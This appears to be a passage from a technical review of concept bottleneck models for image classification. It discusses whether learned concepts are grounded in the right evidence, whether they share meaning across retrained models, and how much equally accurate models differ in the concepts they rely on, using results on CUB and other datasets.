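A model can predict a concept correctly from the wrong evidence. Yan and colleagues describe a model that correctly detects the inner side of a lampshade but responds most strongly to the lamp's stem. Because lampshades and stems usually appear together, concept accuracy and leakage measures may not reveal the mistake. The region training in their evidence-aligned model, EA-CBM, is meant to prevent this.

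Removing all the region training reduced the share of CUB concepts whose strongest evidence was in or near the right place from 98.4% to 17.8%. The usual measures did not reflect this drop. Class accuracy went from 85.9% to 86.2%, and the precision of the concept scores also rose slightly. The location measure is lenient, because it accepts evidence within a 90-by-90-pixel window that only touches the region. The extra labeling may be manageable, since marking regions and concepts on 5% of the training images was enough to beat every other tested method on the location measure, on all six datasets with regions.

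### Swapping parts between models

To test whether a concept has a shared meaning, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the same model twice and pair the concept detector from one copy with the class head from the other. Accuracy should hardly change if "grey legs" means the same in both, but it should fall if the first model's "grey legs" score encodes something that the second model's class head wasn't trained to use.

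They trained five models on CUB with human concept labels. Accuracy averaged 70.7% with matching parts and 70.2% after swapping. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes, they varied the weight on the concept loss, with striking results:

| Weight on concept loss | Accuracy, matching parts | Accuracy, swapped parts | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
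| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

The task has five classes, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. At the lowest weight the concepts are almost meaningless, but this cannot be detected from the accuracy with matching parts.

Training one detector with several class heads helps, because a private code is less useful when every head has to decode it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used five heads and hid a random fifth of the concepts from each one. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy after swapping rose from 26.1% to 48.6%. Adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised it only to 50.5%. At a weight of 0.01, accuracy stayed below 30% with or without the penalty. Stronger concept supervision worked far better than either method.

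If swapping class heads between two models causes only a small loss, the models are not relying on private codes, but they may still share mistakes. For example, two models whose "boat" detectors learned from the same faulty labels will both respond to water, and their class heads will be interchangeable. Shared mistakes matter most for label-free models, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not test. The swap test is still worth running on two vanilla models, and comparing their scores would also show whether retraining inflated the changes in FVLC's baseline.

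The average can also hide disagreement about individual pictures. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The bird was misclassified as a shiny cowbird, which looks similar, and this one concept accounted for a good part of the uncertainty. Averaging the five detectors raised accuracy on CUB to 77.6%, about seven points above a single model, so their errors must differ considerably from picture to picture.

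Someone who wants to rely on one model's explanation could therefore train a few more detectors and check whether they agree on the concepts shown. FVLC's stability conditions would not reveal the problem with the ani. Each detector's answer about the legs could stay the same under any amount of noise, and two of the five would still be confident that the legs are grey while two are confident that they are not.

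### Equally good models with different reasons

Two models can rely on different concepts even when every concept is correct. In their study of the Rashomon set, Feng and colleagues built ten models per dataset whose losses were close to that of a well-trained reference model. The permitted difference was equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points in both class and concept accuracy. They ranked the concepts by their importance to each model and counted the distinct concepts across the ten models' top tens. The count is 10 if all the models have the same top ten concepts and 100 if no two models share any.

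| | AwA2 | CIFAR-10 | CUB | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained to differ | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 |
| Models with different random seeds | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 |

The second row is more relevant to ordinary practice. Changing only the seeds when retraining still produced 36 to 51 important concepts, whereas perfect agreement would give 10. The count includes only models that were accurate enough, so fewer than ten models may have contributed.

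The variation probably looks larger than it would be for FVLC's vanilla model, for two reasons. The whole network was retrained for each seed, whereas the label-free pipeline freezes the backbone. Also, when two concepts nearly always occur together, such as black wings and a black back, weight can shift from one to the other without any real change in what the model's predictions are based on.

Some of the differences are clearly real, however. Among the models trained to differ, one recognised beavers largely by what they lack, including stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied on chewing teeth and small size. For deer, one model gave a lot of weight to "jungle", and another of similar accuracy gave it less. A user might reject "jungle" as a coincidence of the training pictures.

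Stabilising the models would not remove these differences. If FVLC copied all ten models perfectly, it would produce ten stable explanations that differ from one another.

A company could also abuse this choice by training ten models and publishing the one whose explanations look most respectable. Feng and colleagues suggest fixing the selection rule in advance, or reporting the whole set along with the chosen model. Reporting the set would also let users see which concepts nearly all the models rely on and which appear in only one.
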